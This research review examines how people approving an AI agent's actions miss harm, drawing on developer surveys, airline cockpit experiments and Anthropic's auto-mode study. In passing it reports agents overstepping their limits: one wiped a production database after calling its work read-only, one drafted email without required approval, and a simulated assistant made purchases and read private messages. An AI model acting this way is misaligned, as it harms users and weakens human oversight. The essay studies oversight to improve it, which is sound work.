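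In the survey, 73.9% of respondents said they review the agent's changes by hand, and 67.0% said they look at its reasoning or logs. A developer who did this between steps 4 and 11 might well spot the copied settings file. But many people look only when the agent has finished. Just over half of the respondents said they check the result at the end. A final check works for code, which can be corrected, but is too late for a wiped database.

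Practitioners judge permission requests largely by the kind of action. They are much more comfortable with read-only access, and 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully. This helps when the harm is visible in the command. They also consider whether the request fits the task, and 63.6% look more closely at unexpected requests, which helps when only someone who knows the goal can see the harm. Neither habit would protect the developer in the example, who had asked for the reset.

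Their other cues could make things worse. Most (82.2%) said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment. That makes sense if they are right about the environment, but the developer believes she is working with a test database, which stopped being true at step 4. About a third said they check the file a request names, but the reset command names no file. However, 23.4% said they would never let an agent delete anything. If they applied that rule to databases, it would also block harmless resets.

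All of these figures are self-reported. The researchers did not watch anyone answer a prompt, and people may well use clues they would not think to mention in a survey. However, the features they asked for are consistent with their other answers. Of those who answered the permission questions, 57.9% wanted lasting records or audit logs and 45.8% wanted a clearer view of what the agent had accessed. Either feature could have shown the copied file. But 42.1% also said they sometimes skim or skip an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information, so some of them would probably skip the log too.

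### Steps that nobody approved

A developer can roughly infer the task state from the prompts she has already answered only if the agent asked her about every change. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, found that commercial agents often don't ask about every change.

They compared Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex and ChatGPT's chat and agent modes in May and June 2026. They set up each agent in a clean environment and, where the product allowed it, granted a few permissions, such as access to a test Gmail account or a folder. They tried the same tasks under each available setting, then revoked the permissions to see whether the agent lost its access. They found that the products tended towards one of two extremes: frequent prompts, or automatic decisions that the user could neither see nor control.

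ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered, with no apparent way to give approval in advance. In agent mode, where ChatGPT controls a remote browser, users could not set any permissions, and it opened Gmail without asking for approval. Codex had an automatic reviewer that was off by default and, when turned on, applied to every tool in the session.

With its "Needs approval" setting selected, the Claude chatbot still created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log marked the call as requiring no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. An email draft does little harm, but a user who had chosen "Needs approval" would reasonably assume that she had seen every such action. An agent's permissions are also part of the task state, and people can lose track of them. In Claude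 Cowork, Michael and Roesner found no way within the app to revoke a permission once given, such as permission to delete files in a folder, and an old session still had the permission when a user reopened it.

Michael and Roesner could observe these products only from outside, and the companies may have changed them since. Their tests examined permissions and did not measure what approvers understood. The tests do show that approvers should not treat the prompts they remember as a complete history of the agent's actions. Michael and Roesner conclude that frequent prompts can create an appearance of control while users' actual control shrinks.

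Asking for approval at the most dangerous steps does not solve the problem either. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) recommends directing people's attention to changes that are consequential and hard to reverse, among others, before those changes are made. The prompt at step 11 follows this advice exactly. But the reset was harmful because the agent had copied a settings file, a trivial and easily undone step that few designers would interrupt anyone to approve. Shi and DiFranzo also reviewed 63 public papers and documents about agents. They found that 40 clearly described how the agent uses tools, but only 6 clearly described where it stops for a check. Because they chose detailed documents, the gap may be wider elsewhere, though an agent can have checks that its documents don't mention.

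### Evidence on another screen

State-dependent harm is one case of a more general problem, in which the facts that reveal a harm are in different places. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 600 office tasks built around this problem. The benchmark tested AI agents that operate a computer through its screen, not people who approve their actions, so its main results cannot show how often an approver would notice such a harm.

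In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for a woman named Mei Lin. The session's page lists the hot tub at 40 °C. A separate record shows that she is 22 weeks pregnant and has been advised to avoid water above 38 °C. Neither page contains a warning, and the request is innocent. Someone can recognize the danger only by combining these two facts and knowing that the booking is for her. Each task also has a harmless version, here with the tub at 32 °C, so that an agent cannot do well just by refusing. In another version, the user states the danger in one sentence and the screens stay the same.

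Ten configurations of general-purpose models from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and other developers completed the harmful booking in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs. When the user stated the danger, the range fell to between 1.1% and 22.0%. The agents had almost always opened the page with the decisive fact, so missing information does not explain most of the failures. Five configurations of Claude and GPT models completed the harmful booking in at most 3.6% of runs, but three of the five completed only 24.2% to 65.5% of the matching harmless tasks. Those three had a low rate of harm partly because they completed fewer tasks overall, like an approver who refuses many requests.

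Zhou and colleagues also stopped one of the DeepSeek models on the last page before the booking and asked whether the action should go ahead. The model said no in 29% to 45% of the harmful tasks when the fact about the person was in the record on the site it was viewing, but in only 2% to 14% when it had read the fact in an email several screens earlier. An approver who glanced at the settings file at step 4 would face a similar problem at step 11, though people may not forget at the same rate as a language model.

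The most relevant result for approvers comes from a small check on the benchmark, in which two people judged 36 of its scenarios. They first saw single pages, each with the instruction and the date. They reported a risk in 2 of 144 judgements of pages found only in the harmful version, and in 3 of 144 judgements of the corresponding pages in the harmless version. If each reported risk counted as a refusal, they would have a catch rate of 1.4% and a false alarm rate of 2.1%, which are as close to equal as one could expect from so few cases. When they then saw whole tasks, their judgements matched the correct label in 211 of the 212 cases where they gave a definite answer.

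The single pages were slightly informative. One of the two people answered "unsure" for 20 of the 72 pages unique to the harmful version but for only 4 of the 72 unique to the harmless one, usually because an item could be risky for some people. An approver who asked a question whenever she was unsure might therefore catch some harms that she could not identify. That would not work for the reset command, whose text is the same in both sessions. The people who scored near-perfectly on whole tasks also had every relevant page in front of them and only had to look for a risk. The developer at step 11 has her own work to do, and the relevant page is seven steps back.

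## Why pilots approved actions they should have refused

The developer at step 11 has to remember a settings file she barely noticed. An airline pilot who approves a flight computer's proposals is better placed, because the pilot knows the flight and can see its state on the instruments. Pilots still approve proposals they should refuse. The closest precedent for agent approvals is an experiment in *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), in which 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents, each with a different fault to find.

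### Eight descents

During a descent, air traffic control sends the crew a series of clearances, or instructions to fly a certain route, altitude or speed. The experiment examined the expected use of data link, which delivers clearances as digital messages instead of speech and can load them directly into the aircraft's systems. The automation acted on a clearance only if the pilot agreed.

*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) divides the faults into two kinds. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong for the flight. It may break another constraint or regulation, or be impossible to follow, such as a clearance to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is sound, but the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or does the task in an unexpected or undesirable way.

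Pilots often missed the conflicts and so let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They were particularly poor at detecting implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss those in which the automation did more than they expected. *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999), the dissertation behind the experiment, found that trust mattered too. Pilots with high trust in air traffic control did worse, which makes sense because people check a trusted sender less. Pilots with low trust in the automation also did worse, perhaps because they use it less and so know less about what it will do.

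The impossible descent resembles state-dependent harm because "Descend to 14,000 feet" is an ordinary instruction at 20,000 feet but impossible to follow at 10,000. The developer's prompt left out the deciding fact, but these pilots had it on the altimeter. Some still missed it, and automatic loading made that more likely. Olson (2001) explains in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* that pilots whose clearances loaded automatically knew less about the aircraft's current state. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they were slow to intervene or did the wrong thing, such as looking for a fault in the autopilot.

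### Looking for what one expects

Pilots can notice a fault in two ways. In expectation-driven detection, they work out what the automation should do and check the instruments that would confirm it. In signal-driven detection, which Olson calls data-driven, a conspicuous signal, such as a flashing light or a change of colour, attracts their attention whether or not they were looking for it. According to Olson, pilots in highly automated cockpits have largely replaced general instrument scans with checks for what they expect.

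A pilot who checks for each change they expect the automation to make will notice if any are missing. These checks will never reveal unexpected changes, because the pilot has no reason to look for them, so automation that does too much can pass every check.

In Olson's example, a crew has programmed a descent with several altitude restrictions when air traffic control moves the landing to a parallel runway. A pilot selects the new runway in the flight computer, which deletes all the restrictions. Its designers made it do this because changing runways often means landing in the opposite direction, which would make the old restrictions wrong. For a parallel runway, the restrictions still apply, and air traffic control expects the crew to follow them. The pilot checks that the new runway is there and carries on, and the aircraft misses an assigned altitude.

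The flight computer holds the information that would reveal the deletion, but it can show only a small part of its data at once. To find the fault, pilots must suspect that something has changed, remember which page would show it and open that page. In Olson's experiment, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page needed to detect one error still missed the error. He blames the page's cluttered layout of similar-looking numbers. These pilots had the information on the screen but lacked even level 1 awareness of it. The others who opened the page found the error, but they may have opened it because they were already suspicious.

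Expectations also depend on experience. Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours in their current type of aircraft were the least likely to detect the automated system's inappropriate behaviour. Olson suggests that they had forgotten lessons from their initial training and had not yet flown enough to replace them. If that is right, approvers who have used an agent for some months could be worse than beginners at spotting its unexpected behaviour.

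### Storms and wrong runways

An earlier study, *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness* (Hahn and Hansman, 1992), measured how much difference a conspicuous signal makes. Nine Boeing 757 and 767 pilots flew a series of simulated descents, each with five clearance changes, two of them faulty. One faulty clearance sent the aircraft into bad weather, and the other contained a routing error, such as directing it to the starting point of an approach to a different runway.

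The pilots caught 80 of the 83 clearances into weather (96%) but only 55% of the 52 unambiguous routing errors. Hahn and Hansman observed that pilots took an aggressive interest in avoiding storms, and the cockpit map showed the storms and the route together. Both made clearances into weather easier to catch. Routing errors were harder to recognize because controllers routinely change routes for reasons that crews cannot see.

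The way a clearance arrived also mattered. Pilots caught 91% of faults when the simulator drew the new route on their map, 78% when they read the clearance as text and 76% when they heard it. The experiment was too small to confirm this difference, but it did confirm that pilots recognised clearances into weather sooner on the map. They recognised all of these at once when they saw them on the map, compared with 52% when they read them and 56% when they heard them. They caught most of the others later, for instance while repeating the clearance to the controller or programming the flight computer.

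The 52% figure is more relevant to agents than the 96% figure. A developer who approves a database reset may have only seconds to reconsider, while a pilot who accepts a route into a storm has several minutes. Approval prompts are also nearly always text.

Hahn and Hansman's findings on automatic loading and Olson's can both be right, though they seem to conflict. Hahn and Hansman's pilots caught 64% of routing errors when the clearance loaded automatically and 42% when they typed it in, but there were too few cases to confirm the difference, and an unfamiliar keyboard may have distracted those who typed. Automation may free pilots to think about where the flight is going while making them less aware of details such as the present altitude. Hahn and Hansman tested mainly the route, while Olson's descent was impossible because of the plane's altitude. A developer who no longer types commands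 may similarly think more about whether a request fits the goal and less about which database is in the settings.

Pilots in both experiments had good reason to become suspicious, because two in five of Hahn and Hansman's clearances were faulty and every one of Olson and Sarter's descents contained a conflict. They might miss more of these problems in ordinary flying. Hahn and Hansman also scored only the faulty clearances, so a pilot who refused every clearance would have scored perfectly.

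### Why pilots want to be asked

In the earlier survey *Automation management strategies pilot preferences and operational experiences*, 206 airline pilots compared management by consent with full automation and with management by exception, in which the automation can start actions on its own. They strongly preferred management by consent, most often because it gave them control. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, they had a lot to do or the task was not critical.

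Most of the pilots knew from experience that automation could surprise them (78.2% said it had). But requiring their consent protects against surprises only if they can foresee what the automation is about to do. Consent gives pilots some control, because nothing happens without their agreement, but it does little good if they have misunderstood the proposal. Olson describes a study of a flight-planning aid whose suggestions sometimes failed to account for where a storm was heading. Pilots often followed these risky suggestions, although they made the final decision.

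In the survey, pilots were most willing to give up consent under time pressure, and the experiment found that consent also worked badly then. They may only have wanted fewer interruptions, and the survey does not show that they knew their detection got worse. They were also willing to let automation handle uncritical tasks, which is reasonable as long as they can tell which tasks those are.

### Stepping in only at exceptions

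If people overlook faults in proposals they have to approve, designers might prefer to have them intervene only when something goes wrong. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods (1999) tested that arrangement for a planned air traffic control system in which pilots would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only when necessary. They asked four controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher to handle an emergency together under the proposed rules, using a mock radar picture.

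An aircraft lost its radio near two crossing streams of traffic, just after reporting that it was starting to climb. Nobody knew its altitude or where it would go. One controller proposed taking direct control of all the incoming aircraft, which another called "a mad scramble". Having every crew announce its moves in advance would have flooded the controllers with messages. Taking control of only the leading aircraft might have pushed them into the path of those behind. A general warning would have meant little because the controllers didn't know what the silent aircraft would do. In the end the controllers wondered whether they had to do anything, and one pointed out that the pilots could see the aircraft better on their own displays.

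Dekker and Woods describe a double bind in deciding when to intervene. An air traffic controller who intervenes early has little evidence to justify it and must restrict many aircraft, because it is not yet clear which ones are in danger. Waiting for better evidence may leave too little time to use it. They argue that an alarm does not solve this problem, because people will usually set its threshold too early or too late. They recommend that the machine show continuously how much difficulty it is having and what could happen next, so that the supervisor can look into a problem before taking over.

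This was one discussion among six people without time pressure, so it can show what kinds of difficulty arise but not how common they are. The same dilemma can arise when an agent is working. A developer who watched every step could have stopped the agent at step 4, but she would have had little reason to, because it was copying a missing settings file. By the time she had a good reason, the tables might be empty. Under management by consent, the agent stops at a known point, so she doesn't have to decide when to step in, but she still has to recognise that she should refuse at that point.

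### From the cockpit to the prompt

The best-supported lesson for approvers is that they can miss surprises by checking only for what they expect. The developer who approves `npm test` expects test results. If she checks for them afterwards, she finds them and has no reason to look at the customer tables that the tests emptied. Of the three classes of harmful step, state-dependent harm should be the easiest to miss this way, because the command does everything she wanted and something else as well.

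The pilots' catch rates carry over less well to people approving an agent's actions. The pilots had trained on the aircraft and its computer, and those in Hahn and Hansman's study averaged 13,338 flying hours. They were responsible for the flight throughout and could see their speed, altitude and position. Many approvers have none of these advantages, which suggests that they would miss more. But because the agent waits for an answer, time pressure should affect a developer at her desk less, though perhaps not a manager with two minutes between meetings.

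Flight computers also follow fixed rules, so a pilot caught once by the runway change can expect the deletion next time. A developer can likewise learn that `prisma migrate reset` empties a database. But she can't learn from experience with the command which settings file the agent copied in a given session, so she has to check each time. She can ask the agent, which the pilots could not do with their flight computer, but its answer may be wrong. The agent that wiped Wisp's database had just described its work as read-only.

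The colleague on call is more like the relief crew on a long flight, who may have to monitor the results of another pilot's inputs, as Olson points out. The colleague has hardly any expectations to check the prompt against, so he has to rely on signal-driven detection, which works only if the prompt contains a signal. A second approver might not help much. Olson cites research in which the second member of a flight crew caught relatively few errors because both pilots had much the same picture of the situation. Two colleagues who read the same bare prompt would also have the same picture.

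## How often approvers catch a dangerous command

Someone approving an agent's actions usually sees dangerous requests far less often than those pilots saw faults, and has to find them among many harmless ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a large experiment that came closer to these conditions.

### One dangerous prompt per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

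The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers refused only 6 that it allowed. The testers and the classifier both stopped 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
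| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

With this many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points. The table also suggests that a person would have added little to the classifier, since together they would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that it allowed. They refused six, so those 116 commands were probably harder for people to recognise too.

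The commands were "clearly dangerous", so the harm was presumably visible in the text. That makes missing information the least likely of the three reasons for a wrong approval here. Most of the 910 testers who approved either didn't read the command or didn't recognise what it would do. The study can't show which, because the vendor recorded only the answer. Knowing how well the testers could read commands would help, but Anthropic's article calls them "professional testers", while the caption of its chart, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces on his blog, calls them "paid developers".

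The experiment provides much less evidence about state-dependent harm. No group of testers saw more of the action history than another, so the results cannot show whether the history would have helped. Part of the classifier's lead may also come from better information. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, neither of which a person sees in a prompt that shows one command.

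The testers were also not working on their own projects, so some may have noticed the danger but approved anyway because nothing in the test environment mattered to them. The practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they grant requests more readily in isolated environments. But people may be more careful than usual when they know someone is evaluating them. It is hard to say which effect was larger, so the catch rate in ordinary work could be higher or lower than 13.6%.

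Anthropic published the study to justify making auto mode the default for most subscribers a week later. That purpose is no reason to doubt the counts, but the choice of commands favoured the classifier, which Anthropic designed to block destructive and irreversible actions. A test of ambiguous commands might have produced a smaller gap. Even so, approvers caught only about one in seven commands, which is very low given that the commands were chosen for being clearly dangerous.

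### What a 97% approval rate can show

In the same article, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with the 93% it reported in March 2026. The company acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks a rate this high suggests that many users approve by reflex.

An approval rate alone cannot show this. The share of prompts that a user refuses depends on the share that are harmful (*h*), the catch rate (*c*) and the false alarm rate (*f*):

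share refused = *hc* + (1 − *h*)*f*

Suppose that 1 prompt in 100 is harmful. A careful user who refuses every harmful prompt and 2% of the harmless ones refuses 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.02, or about 3% of all prompts. A user who refuses 3% of prompts at random, without reading them, has the same 97% approval rate but catches only about 3% of the harmful ones.

Harmful prompts may well be this rare. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude Code originally required approval for every file write and shell command by default, so most prompts concerned ordinary work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls made by its customers' agents and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. Most irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, are harmless. The estimate is only a rough guide to how often prompts are harmful,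 because a model classified the calls and those that trigger prompts are not a random sample.

The rise from 93% to 97% is also weak evidence of growing carelessness. Agents may have made fewer bad requests by the summer, or the mix of users may have changed. The rate also excludes actions for which users had turned off permission requests. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

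Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. One reason may be that a plan shows where the work is going, which gives people a basis for judging it. But a plan also contains more to disagree with, and rejecting it wastes little effort because the work has not begun. Many rejections are probably requests for a different approach rather than responses to danger. The gap is consistent with the idea that people judge better when they can see more of the task, but it does not test that idea.

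People can also supervise an agent without refusing its requests. In Anthropic's usage data, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, and it does suggest that people were watching. But the most common reasons for interrupting were to supply technical context or corrections (32%) and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). A user could interrupt often for these reasons and still miss a dangerous command.

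### A simulated day of errands

Better evidence comes from studies in which the researcher knows which requests people should have refused. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) ran such a study with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an AI assistant through the same scripted day of sorting an inbox, getting to the airport and finishing plans for a trip.

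The assistant took 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, and the other seven went beyond them (overreach). In those seven, it tried to call the airport, buy $12 travel insurance and a $25 lounge pass, permanently delete an old work timesheet, read the user's bank transactions and private messages, and announce the trip publicly. Each prompt described the action in plain language, with the relevant data, recipient or amount. Participants also knew the goals and followed the day from the start, so they had the information they needed to spot the overreach.

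Yan compared three ways of handling permissions. One group approved or refused each action. A second had an automated reviewer that allowed eight necessary actions and left the other ten, including all seven that were overreach, to the participant. The third group wrote rules before the day began, telling the assistant to go ahead, ask first or never act for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

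| Permission design | People | Average prompts | Overreach approved when asked | Overreach blocked in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 18.0 | 40.3% | 60% |
| Automated review | 44 | 10.0 | 46.1% | 54% |
| Rules written in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 66.8% | 40% |

The people who were asked to approve every action could partly distinguish overreach, meaning actions nobody had asked for, from necessary actions. They refused about 60% of the overreach and only about 6% of the necessary actions. They approved the rest of the overreach even though the information was in front of them. The automated reviewer did not make people better at catching overreach. Seven of the ten prompts it left were overreach, which might have made participants suspicious, but they approved slightly more of it than people did without the reviewer.

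The rules did worst, largely because participants chose "ask first" for 114 of their 140 rules. As a result, 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions came back to them as prompts, and they approved 133. Another 15 went ahead under rules that allowed them, so participants had personally approved 90% of the overreach that took place.

It is less clear why this group approved so much more when asked. Participants who had banned a kind of action never saw prompts for it, so the remaining prompts went to more permissive people. This explains at most part of the difference, because even if participants had refused all 46 of the overreach actions that never reached a prompt, they would have approved 133 of 245, or 54%, compared with 40% in the group that was asked to approve every action. Perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already dealt with the dangerous cases. Yan did not ask for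 their reasons. He also assigned the last recruits only to the rules group, but the difference in blocked overreach was slightly larger among the first, fully randomised participants.

Some of these approvals were surely reasonable, since overreach is not always harmful. Everyone in the rules group who was asked about the airport call allowed it, and a traveller may be glad of cheap insurance. Other approvals are harder to defend. Before the day began, participants had said which actions of this sort an assistant should never take. When their rules later triggered prompts for 56 such actions, they approved 24. They may have reconsidered once they saw the details, or they may have just let the assistant carry on. All three groups reported feeling in control, so approvers' sense of control is a poor guide to which actions they let through.

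These people caught far more than Anthropic's testers, but their task was easier. The prompts were in plain language, over a third of the actions were overreach, and nobody had to answer more than 18 prompts. Most of Anthropic's testers probably found a dangerous command harder to recognise and had less reason to expect one.

### Why refusals fall during a session

Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognise.

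The 5% refusal rate late in the session is less certain than the overall rate of 13.6%. If the refusal rate never exceeded about 17% at any stage, the overall rate implies that at most 28% of testers, or some 300 people, met the dangerous command that late. The 5% would then be based on about 15 refusals at most. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it chose at random when to swap in the dangerous command. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, in which case part of the fall reflects who they were rather than how long they had been working.

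Still, 5% is not far above the 3% of all prompts that ordinary users refuse. If the testers also refused about 3% of harmless prompts, by this point they could barely tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. Under the costs assumed earlier for the database reset, the testers' judgement would have been useful at first, but later it would have been worse than approving everything.

Habituation is an obvious explanation. After 50 similar, harmless boxes, a tester may press "Yes" without reading the next one and miss the danger in its text.

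Loss of awareness could produce the same fall, even in a tester who reads every prompt. Suppose the command deletes a folder. At the fifth prompt, the tester remembers everything the agent has done, and none of it would explain a deletion. By the sixtieth, the tester has lost track of some files the agent created and moved, and the folder could easily be a temporary one. The command looks as drastic as it would have earlier, but the tester no longer has a clear idea of what the agent should be doing, so approving the command means trusting that the agent has a reason for it.

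The result is also consistent with testers coming to trust the agent after a run of harmless prompts. By a standard rule of probability, someone who starts with no idea how often an agent makes dangerous requests should put the chance that the next one is dangerous at 1 in 7 after five harmless prompts and 1 in 52 after fifty. It is reasonable to read less closely as that chance falls, though not to approve a command after seeing that it would wipe a disk. Testers may also have become tired.

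A similar puzzle appears over months when people review code written by agents. Agents often submit code as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a person reviews before it enters the main program. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth, and requests for changes halved. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over roughly the same period, so the reviewers had not just become more lenient overall.

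Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: earned trust, growing workload and habituation. They favour habituation combined with a growing workload, because comments on the code fell by 22% while the typical wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. They argue that reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely. But comments are a poor measure of inspection, because people comment mostly on things they want changed. An equally careful reader would leave fewer comments on better code, and the study did not measure whether the code improved. Missing information is an unlikely cause of the trend, since reviewers can see the entire proposed change in every review.

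### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The trouble with comparing early and late prompts is that two things grow together. By the sixtieth prompt, a tester has answered more requests, which encourages habituation, and the agent has done more work, which makes the task harder to follow. An experiment could separate them by varying three factors at once, in what statisticians call a factorial design:

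- whether the prompt comes with the relevant action history or without it
- whether the dangerous prompt comes early (say, fifth) or late (sixtieth)
- whether the danger is in the text of the command or in the state in which it runs

This gives eight groups, and each tester would see one dangerous prompt at a random moment. The prompt would be either a command to delete the main drive, where the danger is in the text, or the billing program's database reset, where the danger is in the state. Groups without the history would not be able to scroll back to the copied settings file.

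| Danger | History | If habituation causes the fall | If awareness loss causes the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the text | Hidden | Catch rate falls | Catch rate falls |
| In the text | Shown | Catch rate falls about as much | Catch rate falls little |
| In the state | Hidden | Catch rate equals false alarm rate throughout | Catch rate equals false alarm rate throughout |
| In the state | Shown | Catch rate starts higher, then falls | Catch rate starts higher and falls little |

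Anthropic's study roughly covers the first row, where both explanations predict the same result. Their predictions differ in the second row, because a history can remind a tester of what they have forgotten but can't help someone who no longer reads. The last two rows would show how much the history helps when the command alone gives no sign of danger.

The experiment would also need to measure false alarms, because otherwise a group that had only become more nervous would seem better at spotting danger. The harmless prompts in the same sessions would provide this measure for commands whose text shows the danger. If the danger depends on the state of the system, the experiment needs a matching group that sees the same reset command when the settings point to a test database, where it is harmless.

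If the catch rate fell even when testers could see the history, the cause could be habituation, tiredness or trust the agent had earned. Changing the look of the late prompt for some testers would help narrow this down, because a new design may regain the attention of someone who has stopped noticing the old one but gives no new reason to distrust the agent. Researchers could also ask people who have answered no prompts to judge the sixtieth. These people would be fresh but would not know the task, so comparing their results with and without the history would show what awareness contributes when nobody has had time to habituate.

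Such a study is feasible. Suppose the catch rate falls from 17% to 5% without the history, as Anthropic found, and stays at 17% with it. Researchers would need about 256 testers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The four groups with danger in the text would require about 1,025 people, slightly fewer than Anthropic hired. All eight would require about 2,050, not counting the matching groups for false alarms.

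The closest experiment is much smaller. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them malicious. Some of the malicious requests were dangerous by themselves, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, while others were dangerous only because of earlier steps. In one, the agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor, but it built the file from raw data that the user had told it not to share.

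Four groups of 20 people saw different versions of the approval prompt. The group shown a short description of the action approved 55.0% of the malicious requests. The group shown the exact details of the tool call approved 43.3%, and the group also shown the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps approved 32.5%. The fourth group saw the same information as the third, organised around the consequences of the action, and approved 24.2%, though the study was too small to establish that this last improvement was real. Approval of harmless requests fell only from 91.7% with the short description to 87.5% with the log, so most of the extra refusals were of malicious requests.

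This is encouraging evidence that context helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the log, which arrived together with the user's instructions. Those instructions could account for part of the gain. Hossain and colleagues also break down the results by type of danger only for the two fullest versions of the prompt. People with the log approved 10 of 40 requests that were dangerous in themselves and 29 of 80 that were dangerous because of earlier steps. Without the same breakdown for the shorter prompts, it's unclear whether the log helped most where it should in theory. Each volunteer also made only 12 decisions, too few to reach the stage at which Anthropic's testers did worst.

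Even with the short description, these volunteers caught 45% of the malicious requests, over three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. They probably learned to expect trouble, since every second request was malicious. Hossain and colleagues recommend that future studies vary this proportion, because people who rarely meet a violation may behave differently. Dangerous commands would have to be rare in the factorial experiment for its results to apply to ordinary work. The experiment would then take a lot of testers' time, because a tester who reviews 60 prompts provides only one answer about a dangerous command.

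## Measuring what an approver knows

The factorial experiment would use testers' refusals to infer what they know. But nervousness or deference to the agent can also affect whether they refuse. Human-factors researchers measure awareness separately from decisions by asking people questions with known answers.

### Stopping the task to ask

The best-known method is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The researcher freezes a simulation at a moment the participant can't predict, blanks the displays and asks factual questions about the situation. The researcher knows the true state of the simulation at that moment, so each answer can be marked right or wrong. Kaber and Endsley questioned the students with the coloured boxes in this way.

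In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the task keeps running and the displays stay on while the researcher asks one question at a time. Participants may put off a question until they have time for it. The researcher records whether each answer is right and how long it takes. Someone who knows the answer replies at once, and someone who knows where to look replies soon after.

SAGAT tests what people know without looking it up, while SPAM also gives credit for knowing where to find a fact. SPAM may be fairer to an approver with a log open beside the prompt, since she doesn't need to memorise the settings file. But its questions can lead her to look up something she wouldn't otherwise have checked, which makes her seem better informed than she was.

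SAGAT has other drawbacks. It needs a task that can be paused, which mostly confines it to simulators. Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried brain recordings as an alternative for this reason in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*. Approval prompts largely avoid this problem because the agent has already stopped. Writing SAGAT's questions also requires a detailed analysis of the task, and researchers can seldom reuse them for another task.

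Researchers disagree about whether the freezes disturb people. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which brings together 14 systematic reviews, reports that Endsley found no harm to performance in any of 11 studies that looked for it, while another reviewer warned that freezes can alter awareness itself. In Endsley's count, 6 of 15 studies found that SPAM hurt performance or added to workload. SPAM scores also vary with workload, perhaps because people put off questions until they are less busy. Endsley found no relation between SAGAT scores and working memory, which is evidence against SAGAT being mainly a memory test.

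### Endsley's comparison and its critics

In a 2021 meta-analysis, Endsley examined how often each method detected a difference in awareness that researchers expected, for example between two displays or between novices and experts. SAGAT detected one in 85.5% of 152 studies, and SPAM in 64% of its studies. Among the 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended, with freezes during the task, an adequate sample and separate scores for each level or question, the figure was 94%.

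Endsley was comparing her own method, SAGAT, with a rival. The test also has a weakness, because sometimes the expected difference does not exist and a measure is right not to find it. Leaving out studies with small samples would probably make any measure look better. Still, the gap between the two methods is large, and *Measuring Situation Awareness* also tentatively recommends SAGAT as current best practice.

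The count of 47 studies in which awareness predicted performance comes from the same meta-analysis. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, show that this count means little. Endsley counted a paper as full support if at least one of its correlations between awareness and performance was statistically significant, no matter how many others were not. She then averaged only the correlations that were significant or nearly so.

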